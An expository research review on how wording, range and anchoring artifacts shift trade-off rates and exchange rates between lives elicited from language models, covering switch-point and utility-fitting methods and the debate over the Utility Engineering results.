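# Framing, range and anchoring effects on trade-off rates elicited from language models

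## How a trade-off rate is read from a model's choices, and how an artifact shifts it

A trade-off rate, or exchange rate, is the number of units of one good that a language model's choices imply are worth one unit of another. Researchers have estimated such rates for money against waiting time, lives in one country against lives in another, and points in a game against pain described in the prompt. The method comes from economics and psychology, where experimenters infer what people value from what they choose. The experimenter raises or lowers the amount on offer until the choice flips, and takes the amount at that point as the value of the other good. Language models can answer thousands of such questions at little expense, so the method appeals to anyone who wants to know which values a model's answers express, or how an assistant would make trade-offs on a user's behalf.

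The point at which a model's choice flips can move even when what is at stake stays the same. This can happen when the experimenter describes an outcome as a loss instead of a gain, writes "five" for "5", offers a different range of amounts, or shows a large number first. A shift caused by how the question is presented is an artifact. How far an artifact moves the trade-off rate depends partly on the model and partly on how the rate is calculated from its choices, because every method of calculation amplifies some disturbances and dampens others.

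### The price of an hour's wait

Suppose an assistant manages a user's appointments. The user has arrived for a prepaid appointment, and a notification offers a partial refund for waiting another hour in a room with snacks and a bathroom. The user has no other commitments that day. The assistant must answer Yes or No, and the question is how large the refund has to be for it to answer Yes.

In *Cash or Comfort?*, Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) asked six models this question, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They tried 100 refunds from €0.10 to €1,000, each about 10% larger than the last. They asked each question five times because a model that draws its words from a probability distribution can give different answers to the same question.

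The refund and the sixty-minute wait are both stakes, meaning amounts attached to an option, but only the refund varies here. Plotting the share of Yes answers against the refund gives a choice curve, which typically starts near zero, climbs, and levels off near one. Cedro and colleagues define the price of the inconvenience as the switch point, the refund at which the model is as likely to accept as to refuse. For the hour's wait, the six prices ranged from €0.20 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to €11.09 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with GPT-4o at €5.32.

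Such a switch point is a trade-off rate. GPT-4o's choices valued one hour of the user's time at €5.32, though that rate may not hold for other amounts of time. The choices of Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model, valued one hour at €0.96, but the model also accepted waits of up to five hours for roughly €1, so its choices imply no fixed price per hour.

Sometimes the switch point lies outside the amounts offered. In a companion scenario, Mixtral 8x22B refused every payment up to €1,000 for a painful shock at half the user's tolerance, so we can conclude only that its price, if it has one, exceeds €1,000. Some researchers replace such a value, which statisticians call censored, with the end of the range. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (He, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) asked five newer models about a one-hour delay for users in 193 countries, with compensation between 1 and 25 dollars,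 and recorded any switch point beyond those limits as 1 or 25. Under one of its three wordings, Mistral Large 3's recorded value was 25 dollars for every country. That figure means "25 or more", so an average that includes it understates how far the rewording moved the model.

### From a shift in the answers to a shift in the rate

A logistic function describes the S-shape of most choice curves:

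`P(r) = 1 / (1 + exp(-b (ln r - ln r*)))`

Here `r` is the refund, `P(r)` the probability of accepting it, `r*` the switch point and `b` the steepness of the curve. When the refund equals the switch point the exponent is zero and the probability is one half. The formula looks simpler in terms of the odds, meaning the probability of accepting divided by the probability of refusing. The natural logarithm of the odds, the log-odds, rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the refund:

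`log-odds = b (ln r - ln r*)`

The steepness `b` measures how strongly the model's answers respond to money. Doubling the refund multiplies the odds of acceptance by 2 to the power `b`.

Now let an artifact add a constant `d` to the log-odds at every refund. A negative `d` means that the new wording lowers acceptance across the board. The switch point moves to wherever the total comes back to zero:

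`b (ln r - ln r*) + d = 0, hence r = r* × exp(-d/b)`

The artifact multiplies the switch point by `exp(-d/b)`. If `d` is -1, which lowers an acceptance rate of 50% to 27%, the price rises by a factor of 2.7 on a flat curve with `b = 1` and by a factor of 1.2 on a steep one with `b = 5`. The table applies this to GPT-4o's price of €5.32. The slopes are illustrative, not measured.

| Steepness `b` | Acceptance when the refund is twice the switch point | Increase in refund that takes acceptance from 10% to 90% | Factor by which `d = -1` multiplies the price | €5.32 becomes |
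|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 81-fold | 2.7 | €14.46 |
| 2 | 80% | 9-fold | 1.6 | €8.77 |
| 5 | 97% | 2.4-fold | 1.2 | €6.50 |

The disturbance is the same in each row, but the extra money needed to offset it is large where answers hardly respond to money. Rates read from flat curves therefore shift easily, and readers cannot judge how much a rewording might move a published rate unless the slope is reported with it.

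Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness enters the choice of each word, steepens the curve but does not reduce the shift in the switch point. For a one-word answer, the temperature divides the whole log-odds, so it scales `b` and `d` by the same factor and leaves `d/b` unchanged. He and colleagues ran their models at a temperature of 0, and Cedro and colleagues at 1. A model can give the same answer every time at each refund and still have a switch point that a slight rewording moves a long way.

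Measured slopes vary widely between models. Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, told nine models to maximise their points in a game in which the highest-scoring option came with a stated pain of between 1 and 10. They fitted a logistic curve with intercept β0 and slope β1 to the choices and computed the switch point as -β0/β1. Because they used the pain rating itself and not its logarithm, a shift `d` in the log-odds adds -d/β1 to the switch point instead of multiplying it. The slope was -2.79 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and -0.11 for Llama 3.1 8B, so one unit of log-odds would move Claude's switch point by about 0.4 on the pain scale and Llama's by about nine, nearly the length of the scale. Llama 3.1 8B never switched from mostly choosing points to mostly avoiding pain, but the formula still gives it a switch point,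 as it does for any slope other than zero.

The logistic curve is an idealisation in other ways too. Cedro and colleagues found mostly sharp and orderly boundaries, but DeepSeek V3 tended to refuse refunds of exactly €10, €100 and €1,000 in the waiting scenario, so its acceptance curve dips at those amounts instead of rising smoothly. An artifact may flatten a curve as well as shift it, and then no single `d` describes the artifact's effect.

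### Exchange rates from fitted utilities

One switch point is enough to find the trade-off rate between money and an hour of time. Comparing lives in a dozen countries this way would take a separate curve for each pair of countries. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) instead assigns every outcome a number, its utility, and calculates the rates from those numbers.

Mazeika and colleagues show the model two outcomes, labelled A and B, describe them as observations about the state of the world, and ask which implied state it would prefer. The model must reply with one letter. In most experiments they asked each question ten times. They also put each pair in both orders and pooled the answers, which is called counterbalancing. In both orders, GPT-4o chose a car over 1,000 dollars and 10,000 dollars over a car, but when offered a car or 3,000 dollars, it answered "A" whichever came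 first. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the constant "A" as the model's way of expressing indifference when it has to choose. Pooling the two orders turns these answers into a 50–50 split, which puts the switch point near 3,000 dollars, where it seems to belong.

From the pooled choices they then fitted a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It treats the utility of an outcome as a random draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and gives the probability that the model prefers outcome x to outcome y as

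`P(x over y) = Φ((μx - μy) / √(σx² + σy²))`

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-curve that closely resembles the logistic one. A fitting program searches for the means and variances that best reproduce all the choices at once. Asking about every possible pair would cost too much, so the procedure starts from a random selection and afterwards favours pairs whose fitted means lie close together and which have come up seldom.

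Rates between goods need one more step. Each outcome states a quantity, such as 100 lives in a given country, and for each good X the method fits a curve through the utilities of its different quantities:

`U_X(N) = a_X ln N + b_X`

(The intercept `b_X` has nothing to do with the steepness `b` of the choice curve.) The logarithm expresses diminishing returns, since going from 10 to 20 lives adds as much utility as going from 100 to 200. Mazeika and colleagues dropped any good for which the mean squared error of this fit exceeded 0.05. To find how many units of X equal a given amount of Y, one sets the two curves equal:

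`a_X ln N_X + b_X = a_Y ln N_Y + b_Y`

If the two goods share a slope `a`, the solution is a constant rate:

`N_X / N_Y = exp((b_Y - b_X) / a)`

This formula has the same form as the earlier one. The difference between intercepts replaces the log-odds shift, and the slope, which measures the response to quantity, replaces `b`. Because of the exponential, adding to the difference again multiplies the rate. Mazeika and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Ten is the exponential of about 2.3, so the intercepts differ by 2.3 times the slope. If the slope were 0.5, a value chosen for illustration, an artifact that moved one intercept by 0.35 would double or halve the rate. That shift is about 6% of the range of the fitted utilities, which run from about -3 to 3. Mazeika and colleagues report high correlations between utilities elicited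 under different phrasings, but a correlation can stay close to one even when intercepts shift by this much.

An artifact leaves the rate unchanged if it raises the intercepts of both goods equally or multiplies all utilities by the same factor. It shifts the rate if it acts on one good more than the other, or on quantity alone. For example, an intercept gap of 0.23 gives a rate of ten to one if the slope is 0.1, but 1.6 to one if the slope is 0.5. An extreme rate can therefore come from a strong preference between two groups, or from a slight preference combined with a weak response to quantity, and you cannot tell which from the rate alone.

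When the slopes are unequal, the rate depends on the starting quantity, and converting one unit of Y into X gives a different answer from converting one unit of X into Y and taking the reciprocal. Mazeika and colleagues combined comparisons in both directions to obtain reciprocal rates. Parity, a rate of one to one, means that a unit of either good counts the same.

A good utility fit is weak evidence that the rates are free of artifacts. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the elicitation on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, in four domains. The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 94.4%, and no model fell below 88.9% in any domain. This shows that the choices are consistent under one way of asking, but a wording that shifted every choice in a consistent direction would produce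 just as good a fit with different rates. Zhou and Ackerman also promised the models a highly ranked or a low-ranked outcome as the reward for good writing. Blind judges preferred the work done for the highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. So the rates summarise how a model answers a questionnaire and may not predict anything else.

### What the model can see

The way the experimenter presents the stakes determines which artifacts are possible, because a number can't influence a model's answer if it never entered the model's input. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026) compares three ways of presenting them: each question in its own prompt, a series of questions with the model's earlier answers in view, and a whole list in one prompt.

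With a fresh context, the experimenter opens a new conversation for every question, so the model sees that question's wording and numbers and the order and labels of its options, but none of the other refunds in the experiment. Gain or loss wording and the format of the numerals can still affect its answers. An anchor, a number seen before the answer that pulls the answer towards itself, can act only if it is in the question. For example, the quantity in option A can act as an anchor when the model goes on to read option B. The span of refunds cannot influence the answers, but it can influence the result, because the experimenter may have to estimate the switch point from a fitted curve in a region with few or no refunds. The curve fitting alone may therefore produce a range effect, a shift in the switch point caused by the span or spacing of the stakes.

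A sequence keeps earlier questions and answers in the conversation. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) describes a common way to build one, in which the experimenter writes the model's first answer into the history as the model's own message, keeping only the label, and then asks the second question. The model's input then includes the earlier refunds, the direction they are moving, and its own replies. The first refund can serve as an anchor for all the later ones.

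A model's earlier replies can also shift its later choices. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, fixed a model's first answer as Yes or No, asked a different question about the same subject ("Is chess a sport?", then "Is chess mainly a hobby?"), and measured the difference in the log-odds of the second answer. That difference is the `d` of the choice-curve formula. In all 22 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), removing a single internal direction took away most of the effect. The sign of the effect was less consistent, as pushing along that direction moved the second answer the opposite way for 14 to 49% of questions in three instruction-tuned models, and for 96% in a fourth, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. The questions concerned chess and politicians, not sums of money, so it remains unknown how strongly accepting one refund affects the next decision.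 Experimenters who offer a rising series of refunds in one conversation should not assume that earlier answers always shift later ones the same way.

A price list is a series of choices with rising or falling stakes, and its results depend on whether the model gets the choices in sequence or as a whole list. When the whole list is in one prompt, the model can see the smallest refund, the largest, and the gaps between them before it answers, and it can see its earlier answers as it writes each new one. This format gives range and order effects the most opportunity to shift the answers. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) tested order effects in such a design, with Google's Gemini filling in a 36-item questionnaire in a single call for each of 1,141 simulated people. Shuffling the items raised the averages on five-point scales by 0.05 to 0.30 points compared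 with the fixed order.

Marks and Vollberg used ratings to measure how much the presentation matters. They asked models to rate how winning or losing between £0.20 and £12 would feel, on a scale from -50 to +50, and fitted curves in which the rating grows as the amount raised to some power. Two models, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, were tested with all three presentations in June 2026. The power was about 0.16 to 0.20 when each amount was rated in a fresh context, 0.34 to 0.56 when earlier ratings were in view, and 0.87 to 0.98 when the amounts came in a whole list. Sixty times as much money little more than doubles the rating at a power of 0.2 and multiplies it by 55 at 0.98.

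These results are ratings from two models, not choices, and showing the whole list also changed the format of the reply. The sequence kept the format of one rating per prompt, though, and shifted the results in the same direction. Suppose someone derives a rate by finding the two amounts that earn equal ratings, and an artifact raises one rating by 10%. If ratings grow as the 0.2 power of the amount, the matching amount changes by 61%, compared with 10% at a power of 0.98. Letting the model compare amounts steepens its response to them, which protects the rate against small disturbances but exposes it to anchoring and range effects that rating each amount in a fresh context rules out.

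### When two descriptions are equivalent, and why shifts are ratios

Calling a shift an artifact assumes description invariance, the principle in decision theory that equivalent descriptions of a choice should lead to the same choice, and so to the same rate. "60 minutes" and "one hour" are equivalent on any reading, so if they give different prices, at least one price is wrong. A gain frame and a loss frame describe the same outcomes, the gain frame by what is kept or saved and the loss frame by what is lost.

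Equivalent wordings rarely give identical answers, so careful experimenters measure a paraphrase baseline, which is how much answers change under a rewording that keeps both frame and meaning. They use it as the noise level when judging other effects. That noise can be high, as in the rewordings tested by He and colleagues, where Mistral Large 3's average compensation by continent lay between 9 and 18 dollars under two wordings and was a flat 25 dollars under the third.

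Many cases are less clear than minutes and hours. A prompt that specifies an appointment with a lawyer adds information, so a higher price for the wait may be reasonable. In the *Utility Engineering* template, an option that mentions lives saved in one country does not state what happens to the people in the other option. The pair can be read as a choice between two rescues, where the group not chosen dies, or as two pieces of news, where its fate is unknown. Stating the deaths changes the question only under the news reading. GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities were weaker in a rerun of the exchange rates that spelled out the losses, but whether that exposed an artifact or measured something else depends on which reading one accepts.

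Shifts of either sort are best compared as ratios. Adding one euro would multiply Gemini 2.0 Flash's price for an hour's wait by six but raise Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by 9%, whereas the factor `exp(-d/b)` does not depend on the starting price. A rate can also be stated equally well in either direction, since ten American lives per Japanese life is the same rate as a tenth of a Japanese life per American life. Halving the first number is the same change as doubling the second, but the two have the same size only on a logarithmic scale. *UtilityBench* (2026), which estimates how bad different errors are from comparisons between them, uses a logarithmic scale, so equal differences in fitted log-worth always give equal ratios of severity.

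The same rule applies to averages. If an artifact multiplies a price by 2.7 when the money comes first and divides it by 2.7 when the money comes second, the geometric mean of the two prices recovers the original, while the ordinary mean overstates it by 54%. Logarithms also allow an artifact and a rate to be compared on the same scale. In natural logarithms, a factor of 2.7 is 1.0 and a rate of ten to one is 2.3, so an artifact of that size, if it pushed the rate away from parity, would account for a little over two fifths of the rate's distance from parity on that scale.

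## Exchange rates between lives when the losses are spelled out

The most direct known test of how wording affects a published exchange rate was run by nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous critic who used the code that Mazeika and colleagues released with their February 2025 paper. The test calculated the rates twice, once with the original question and once with a rewritten one. GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities were weaker with the rewritten question.

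The critic gives an example of the original question in which option A is "600 people who identify as Christian are saved from terminal illness" and option B is the same sentence about 500 Muslims.

The rewritten question also states what happens to the other group. Option A still saves the 600 Christians and adds that "500 people who identify as Muslim die from terminal illness". Option B saves the 500 Muslims and adds that the 600 Christians die. If the original is read as a choice between two rescues, both versions should give the same rates.

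The rates differed widely. The table lists GPT-4o's results, with each life valued in either Japanese or atheist lives. The last two columns are calculated from the critic's figures.

| Life valued | Reference life | Original question | Rewritten question | Factor of change | Share of the log distance from parity that disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | Japanese | 0.16 | 0.60 | 3.8 | 72% |
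| Nigerian | Japanese | 1.87 | 1.21 | 1.5 | 70% |
| Christian | atheist | 0.17 | 0.73 | 4.3 | 82% |
| Muslim | atheist | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 44% |

For US lives, the rate rose from 0.16 to 0.60, or from -1.83 to -0.51 in natural logarithms. Parity is zero on the log scale, so the rewriting removed 1 - 0.51/1.83, or 72%, of the distance from parity. Muslim lives are the exception to the pattern, but the critic gave those rates to only one decimal place. Rounding alone means the 44% could be between about 32% and 55%.

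The order of the groups stayed the same in both sets, but the spread shrank. One Nigerian life was worth about twelve US lives under the original question and about two under the rewritten one. A Muslim life went from being worth about nine Christian lives to just under two. These ratios do not depend on which group serves as the reference.

Some of these shifts could be noise. The critic gave no error bars and doubted whether the rewritten rate of 1.4 Christian lives per atheist life could be told apart from parity. The original wording also didn't reproduce the published figures exactly. It gave 6.2 US lives per Japanese life and 5.9 Christian lives per atheist life, where Mazeika and colleagues had reported roughly ten for both. The critic, who had read the answer probabilities directly instead of sampling answers, considered these results close to the paper's, but they differ by a factor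 of 1.6 to 1.7. The shifts for Nigerian and Muslim lives are smaller than this, while those for US and Christian lives are more than twice as large. The effect of the rewriting on the US rate should be measured from 6.2 to 1.7, not from the published ten, because the difference between ten and 6.2 arose under the original wording.

Mazeika and colleagues had checked their utilities against changes of framing, but the framings they describe only reword the question, such as "Which option do you prefer?" against "Which of these choices would you select?", and keep the descriptions of the outcomes the same. The correlations they used to measure agreement would barely have reflected the critic's result. Across Nigeria, Japan and the United States, which give only three points, the logarithms of the rates under the two templates correlate at above 0.99, although the rate of 6.2 fell to 1.7.

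### One life against thirty dollars

The critic first suspected the wording because of a choice put to GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. Option A saved one Muslim "who would otherwise die" from terminal illness, and option B gave the model $30 to use however it wanted. GPT-4o-mini chose the money with a probability of 68%. When the options were swapped, it chose the life with a probability of 99.999%. It favored "B" both times, and averaging the two orders gives the life a probability of about 66%.

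The critic then asked the model to explain choosing the money. The model called the $30 a tangible benefit and said option A gave too little context about how the rescue affected the larger world. It did not acknowledge that taking the money meant letting someone die. To the critic, the model seemed to be comparing two pieces of news: a sick person somewhere has recovered, which happens every day, or somebody is about to hand over $30, which does not. On that reading, it is reasonable to prefer the money. When the rewritten options stated that the person dies if the model takes the $30, GPT-4o-mini chose the life with a probability above 99.9%, whichever option came first.

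Mantas Mazeika, the paper's first author, could not reproduce the original choice. In OpenAI's web playground, he saw the model choose the life more than 95% of the time. When the critic tried again, identical input gave sometimes about 60% for the money and sometimes about 90% for the life, and one pattern persisted over several calls before the other appeared. Mazeika reported no such instability and said that repeated runs of the whole experiment gave nearly identical exchange rates. He also pointed out that the fitted utilities put nearly all sums of money below the saved lives, so this choice had little effect on the rates between countries. The critic had seen the same ranking and replied that the $30 case was only a starting point for the argument about wording.

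A choice that reverses with the order of the options and changes between identical calls is almost no evidence of the value the model's answers place on a life. The model's explanation is also weak evidence because, as Mazeika noted, a model can justify whichever letter it has already given. The rewritten version did at least produce the same answer in both orders, which suggests that the original left out something the model had to fill in.

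### Two pieces of news or two rescues

Mazeika accepted part of the criticism. He and his colleagues had deliberately designed the prompts so that the model would evaluate the states of the world implied by hearing a piece of news. Each option described a change from an assumed baseline, and they had not meant the options to be mutually exclusive. Telling the model that they were would change the states it was evaluating, so he would not expect exactly the same utilities.

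He said the team had at first asked only about people "saved from terminal illness", and later added "who would otherwise die" to check that the quality of healthcare in different countries was not influencing the answers. The change hardly affected the size of the utilities. He also said that letting the model reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to one, though he gave no figures at that point. He agreed that a model does not have a single utility function, and proposed that the value it assigns to a state depends on how much computation it can use in considering that state.

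The critic found this explanation reasonable but inconsistent with the published claims. Mazeika and colleagues wrote that GPT-4o values American lives far less than Chinese ones, and called such results morally concerning biases. Most readers would take that as a statement about the lives themselves. But if the prompts measure reactions to news, the utility of a rescue also depends on what the news implies about the rest of the world. In the critic's example, news that someone in Nigeria has recovered from malaria is clearly good, because the disease is common there, while the same news about someone in the United States is more ambiguous, because it may point to an outbreak. A person who values both lives equally could still prefer the Nigerian news, and the method would record that as a higher value for Nigerian lives.

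Mazeika replied that terminal illness occurs everywhere, so we learn nothing unusual about a country from hearing that a thousand people there are terminally ill. He considered "valuing lives from country X above country Y" a fair description of a preference over changes from a baseline. He also argued that a prompt about people "who would otherwise die" implies fairly clearly that only one group survives.

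The critic thought this contradicted the earlier statement that the options were not exclusive, and also questioned the published plot of country rates. The released code contained two versions of the terminal-illness question, and the accompanying notebook produced a plot identical to the published one from the version without "who would otherwise die". The critic asked why stating the losses shrank the gaps so much if the published rates did rest on the clearer wording. The discussion ended without an answer. Pirate Wires, an online publication, instead attributes the plot to a measure in the code called "deaths". If that is right, the original question in the critic's rerun may not be the one behind the published figure of ten US lives per Japanese life, which would help explain why the rerun gave 6.2.

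Mazeika's defence of coherence succeeds. A model can assign different utilities to "600 people are saved" and "600 people are saved and 500 die" without contradiction if the two descriptions stand for different states of the world. But the same defence undercuts the claim that GPT-4o would trade ten US lives for one Japanese life, because a trade requires giving something up. If the original options were not exclusive, the question did not involve a trade. If they were exclusive, the rewritten question is equivalent to the original, and the drop from 6.2 to 1.7 is an artifact. Either way, the results do not support ten to one, or 6.2 to one, as GPT-4o's exchange rate between lives. The order of the groups is better supported, since it did not change when the question was rewritten.

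The robustness check that Mazeika cited is compatible with the critic's result. The phrase "who would otherwise die" specifies what would happen to the group in an option if nobody saved it, but only the rewritten question specifies what happens to the group in the other option.

The critic showed that the size of the rates depends heavily on the wording, at least for GPT-4o and in one run of each version. The cause is much less certain. The only evidence that the model treats the options as news is one explanation from a different model and the change in the rates, which other mechanisms would also produce. There is also no reason to take 1.7 as GPT-4o's true rate, since the critic expected other reasonable wordings to produce other ratios.

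### Loss wording and explicit cost

The rewritten question makes two changes at once. It describes outcomes by who dies (loss wording), and it states what happens to the group the model does not choose (the opportunity cost). Either change could have moved the rates.

The effect of the loss wording can be estimated if one assumes that the value of an option is the sum of its parts. Write `S_X(N)` for the value of saving N people from group X and `L_X(N)` for how bad their deaths would be. In the rewritten question, option A saves N people from X while M people from Y die, and option B does the reverse. The model should prefer A when

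`S_X(N) - L_Y(M) > S_Y(M) - L_X(N)`

which rearranges to

`S_X(N) + L_X(N) > S_Y(M) + L_Y(M)`

So the rewritten question compares the combined weight of a group's rescue and its deaths, while the original compares rescues only. With logarithmic curves as before, and with a steepness of `a` for rescues and `a'` for deaths that is the same for every group, the new rate is a weighted average on the log scale:

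`log rate (rewritten) = [a × log rate (rescues) + a' × log rate (deaths)] / (a + a')`

For US against Japanese lives, the logarithm of the rate is -1.83 for rescues and -0.51 for the rewritten questions. If GPT-4o's answers put American and Japanese deaths at parity, the formula requires `a'` to be about 2.6 times `a`, so the answers would be 2.6 times as sensitive to the number of deaths as to the number of rescues. If deaths and rescues had the same steepness, GPT-4o would have to value one American life at 2.25 Japanese lives when asked only about deaths, the opposite of the original preference. The additive assumption may also be wrong, because stating the losses may change the question the model answers, as the critic believed. The critic's figures are consistent with all of these explanations.

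Experimenters could separate them by varying the two features independently:

| | Options state who survives | Options state who dies |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of exclusivity | A: 600 Christians survive. B: 500 Muslims survive. | A: 500 Muslims die. B: 600 Christians die. |
| An opening sentence says that only one group can survive | Same options | Same options |

Comparing the two columns isolates the effect of the loss wording, and comparing the two rows isolates the effect of the opportunity cost. The design would also show whether the effect of one feature depends on the other. Running the critic's version as a fifth condition would test the additive assumption. The right-hand column measures the rate and steepness for deaths, so the formula predicts where the fifth rate should fall. If it falls closer to parity than predicted, stating both groups' fates side by side has an effect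 of its own. One possible reason is that the critic's version gives each number twice, which may make the answers more sensitive to quantity.

The analysis would have to allow for utilities that fall as the number of deaths rises, which makes the fitted slope negative but leaves the exchange-rate formula valid. Each condition would also need several rewordings with the same meaning, as a paraphrase baseline. Two runs of supposedly the same question can differ by a factor of 1.6, so a difference of a factor of 1.3 between conditions would mean little.

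### Later tests

No published experiment appears to have used this design, and nobody seems to have rerun the critic's rewritten question on models released in 2025 or 2026. An October 2025 update of the exchange rates covered newer models but used a method similar to the original. Two other experiments changed the question in different ways.

*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports an experiment in which GPT-4o compared lives from different countries on two scales. The four-point scale forced it to favour one side, as the original question does, and produced a hierarchy of countries much like the published one. On the five-point scale, which had a neutral midpoint, GPT-4o consistently rated the lives as equal. This doesn't prove that its answers contain no preference, because a neutral answer is also the safe one for a chat assistant, and a model with a slight preference may choose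 the midpoint too. But it does suggest that any preference is weak enough to disappear when the model can give a neutral answer, which is hard to reconcile with a willingness to give up ten lives for one.

The critic had also predicted that framing effects in a real decision would be far stronger than those from rewriting a template. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (June 2026), Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues tested something close to this by changing the task in which the choice appeared. They asked five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B, to choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. The models could reason for up to 768 tokens (word fragments) before answering. Changing the task shifted the exchange rates between outcomes by a median factor of 2.47, far more than paraphrasing did.

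That is comparable to the critic's shifts of 1.2 to 4.3, but GPT-4o was not among the five models, and the 2.47 covers rates between many kinds of outcome, not only lives in different regions. The result does bear on Mazeika's remark about reasoning, because even if reasoning brings rates closer to one, models that reasoned before answering still gave different rates in different tasks.

A bare question, with no task attached, is not a neutral reference point either. When Trhlik and colleagues had the same models compare 15 countries on traits such as culture and life expectancy, all five models leaned further towards the Global North without a task than they did on average across the five settings. Published exchange rates between lives come from bare questions like these. The trait comparisons involve no amounts, so they cannot show how far those rates would move, or in which direction,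 if the model were given a task.

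## Gain and loss wording in risky choices and in buying and selling prices

A well-known psychology problem, published by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in 1981, changes only the wording, unlike the rewritten question about lives. A disease threatens to kill 600 people, and the reader must pick one of two programs. In the gain frame, one program saves 200 people for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and otherwise saves nobody. In the loss frame, 400 people die for certain under one program, and the other has a one-in-three chance that nobody dies and otherwise lets all 600 die. The certain program was chosen by 72% of people in the gain frame and only 22% in the loss frame, according to *Exactly*, a post on the blog Data Colada (Joe and Leif, 2013).

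Kahneman and Tversky's explanation, prospect theory, starts from a reference point, the outcome that a person treats as neutral. Everything better counts as a gain and everything worse as a loss. "200 saved" puts the reference point at 600 deaths, so every survivor is a gain, and "400 die" puts it at no deaths, so every death is a loss. A standard version of the theory gives a change of x from the reference point the value

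`v(x) = x^σ for a gain, and v(x) = -λ × (-x)^σ for a loss`

An exponent σ below 1 means that each additional life counts for less than the one before. A loss counts λ times as much as a gain of the same size, where λ is the loss-aversion coefficient.

This illustration uses σ = 0.5 and leaves out the theory's further adjustment of probabilities. In the gain frame, the certain rescue is worth the square root of 200, or 14.1, and the gamble is worth a third of the square root of 600, or 8.2, so the certain program has the higher value. In the loss frame, the certain deaths are worth -20λ and the gamble -16.3λ, so the gamble has the higher value. The reversal comes from the curvature and the change in reference point, not from λ, which multiplies both values in the loss frame. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) point out in *Mind the (DH) Gap!* that λ and the decisiveness of the choices cannot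 be told apart when every outcome is a loss. Loss aversion matters when a choice mixes gains with losses, as when someone gives up an object for money.

If an experimenter varies the number of people the certain program saves, the same arithmetic predicts the switch point, the number at which the reader is indifferent between the programs. With σ = 0.5, the switch point is 67 in the gain frame and 333 in the loss frame, a fivefold difference. With σ = 0.9, the two numbers are 177 and 218, which differ by a factor of 1.2.

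David Mandel objected that readers may not take the two frames as equivalent, because they may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". The certain program then saves 200 or more people in the gain frame and 200 or fewer in the loss frame, so it makes sense to switch to the gamble in the loss frame. Adding "exactly" should remove the difference. In Mandel's experiment, 58% chose the certain program in the gain frame and 26% in the loss frame with the usual wording. With "exactly", the figures were 59% and 43%. The gap halved, but with about 38 people per group the reduction was not statistically significant.

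Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson repeated the experiment with about 98 people per group and found a strong framing effect even when the wording included "exactly". Their colleague Uri Simonsohn, who uses that wording in class every year, found 63% under one framing and 25% under the other among 250 students over two years. Mandel published a longer reply, but the larger samples favour a real framing effect in people. These results don't show whether a language model treats a bare number as a minimum.

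### Six models with more or less to read

In November 2026, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, gave problems of this kind to six models released in 2024 and 2025. The four scenarios were a disease outbreak with 600 people at risk, a reserve fund of $600,000, a storm threatening 600 units of city equipment, and a wildfire threatening 600 hectares of forest. In each, the safe option saves a third for certain and the risky option saves either everything or nothing. The outbreak and storm scenarios give the chance of success as one in three, and the other two give it as somewhere between 10% and 50%.

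Chandramouli and Gernand's original outbreak and fund scenarios use gain wording, and their storm and wildfire scenarios use loss wording, so a difference between the two pairs could come from the topics rather than the wording. They therefore added a mirrored version of each scenario, with the same facts in the opposite frame. They also used two paraphrases of each original that kept its frame.

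Before choosing, a model could open some of seven information cards, up to a limit of two, three or four, or none at all when the limit was zero. Each card gave one line about each option under a heading such as cost, timing, reliability or worst case. Every combination of scenario, version and card limit ran 30 times at a temperature of 1, each time in a fresh context with the options in random order. After one exclusion, 11,519 choices remained.

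The framing gap is the percentage of safe choices under gain wording minus the percentage under loss wording. The table shows the comparison that weights every topic equally in both frames, and the gaps were calculated before rounding.

| Model | Safe choices without cards, gain / loss | Gap without cards | Gap with 2 cards | Gap with 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% / 38% | 62 | 11 | 4 |
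| GPT-4o | 100% / 59% | 41 | 15 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% / 28% | 69 | 2 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% / 70% | 27 | 17 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% / 5% | 79 | 44 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% / 23% | 60 | 36 | 66 |

Without cards, all six models showed the human pattern, with gaps between 27 and 79 points. With four cards, GPT-4.1's gap nearly vanished. GPT-4o-mini's gap shrank with two cards, but with four it was slightly larger than without cards. Chandramouli and Gernand had decided to treat a gap as unimportant only if its whole confidence interval fell within a 10-point limit. Only two of the 18 combinations of model and card limit met this standard.

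Chandramouli and Gernand give two reasons to be cautious about concluding that information removes the framing effect in the better models. First, the prompt without cards asked for an immediate answer, while the others had the model choose cards in one turn and answer in the next, so some of the drop may come from the change of format. Second, the cards were one-sided. Only the benefits card mentioned an advantage of the gamble, and at the higher limits the models opened the worst-case card in at least 90% of runs. Under loss wording, a model that leans towards the gamble then reads mostly reasons against it, and its answers move towards the safe option. Since nearly all answers under gain wording were already safe, this shift alone would shrink the gap, even if the model were as sensitive to the frame as before.

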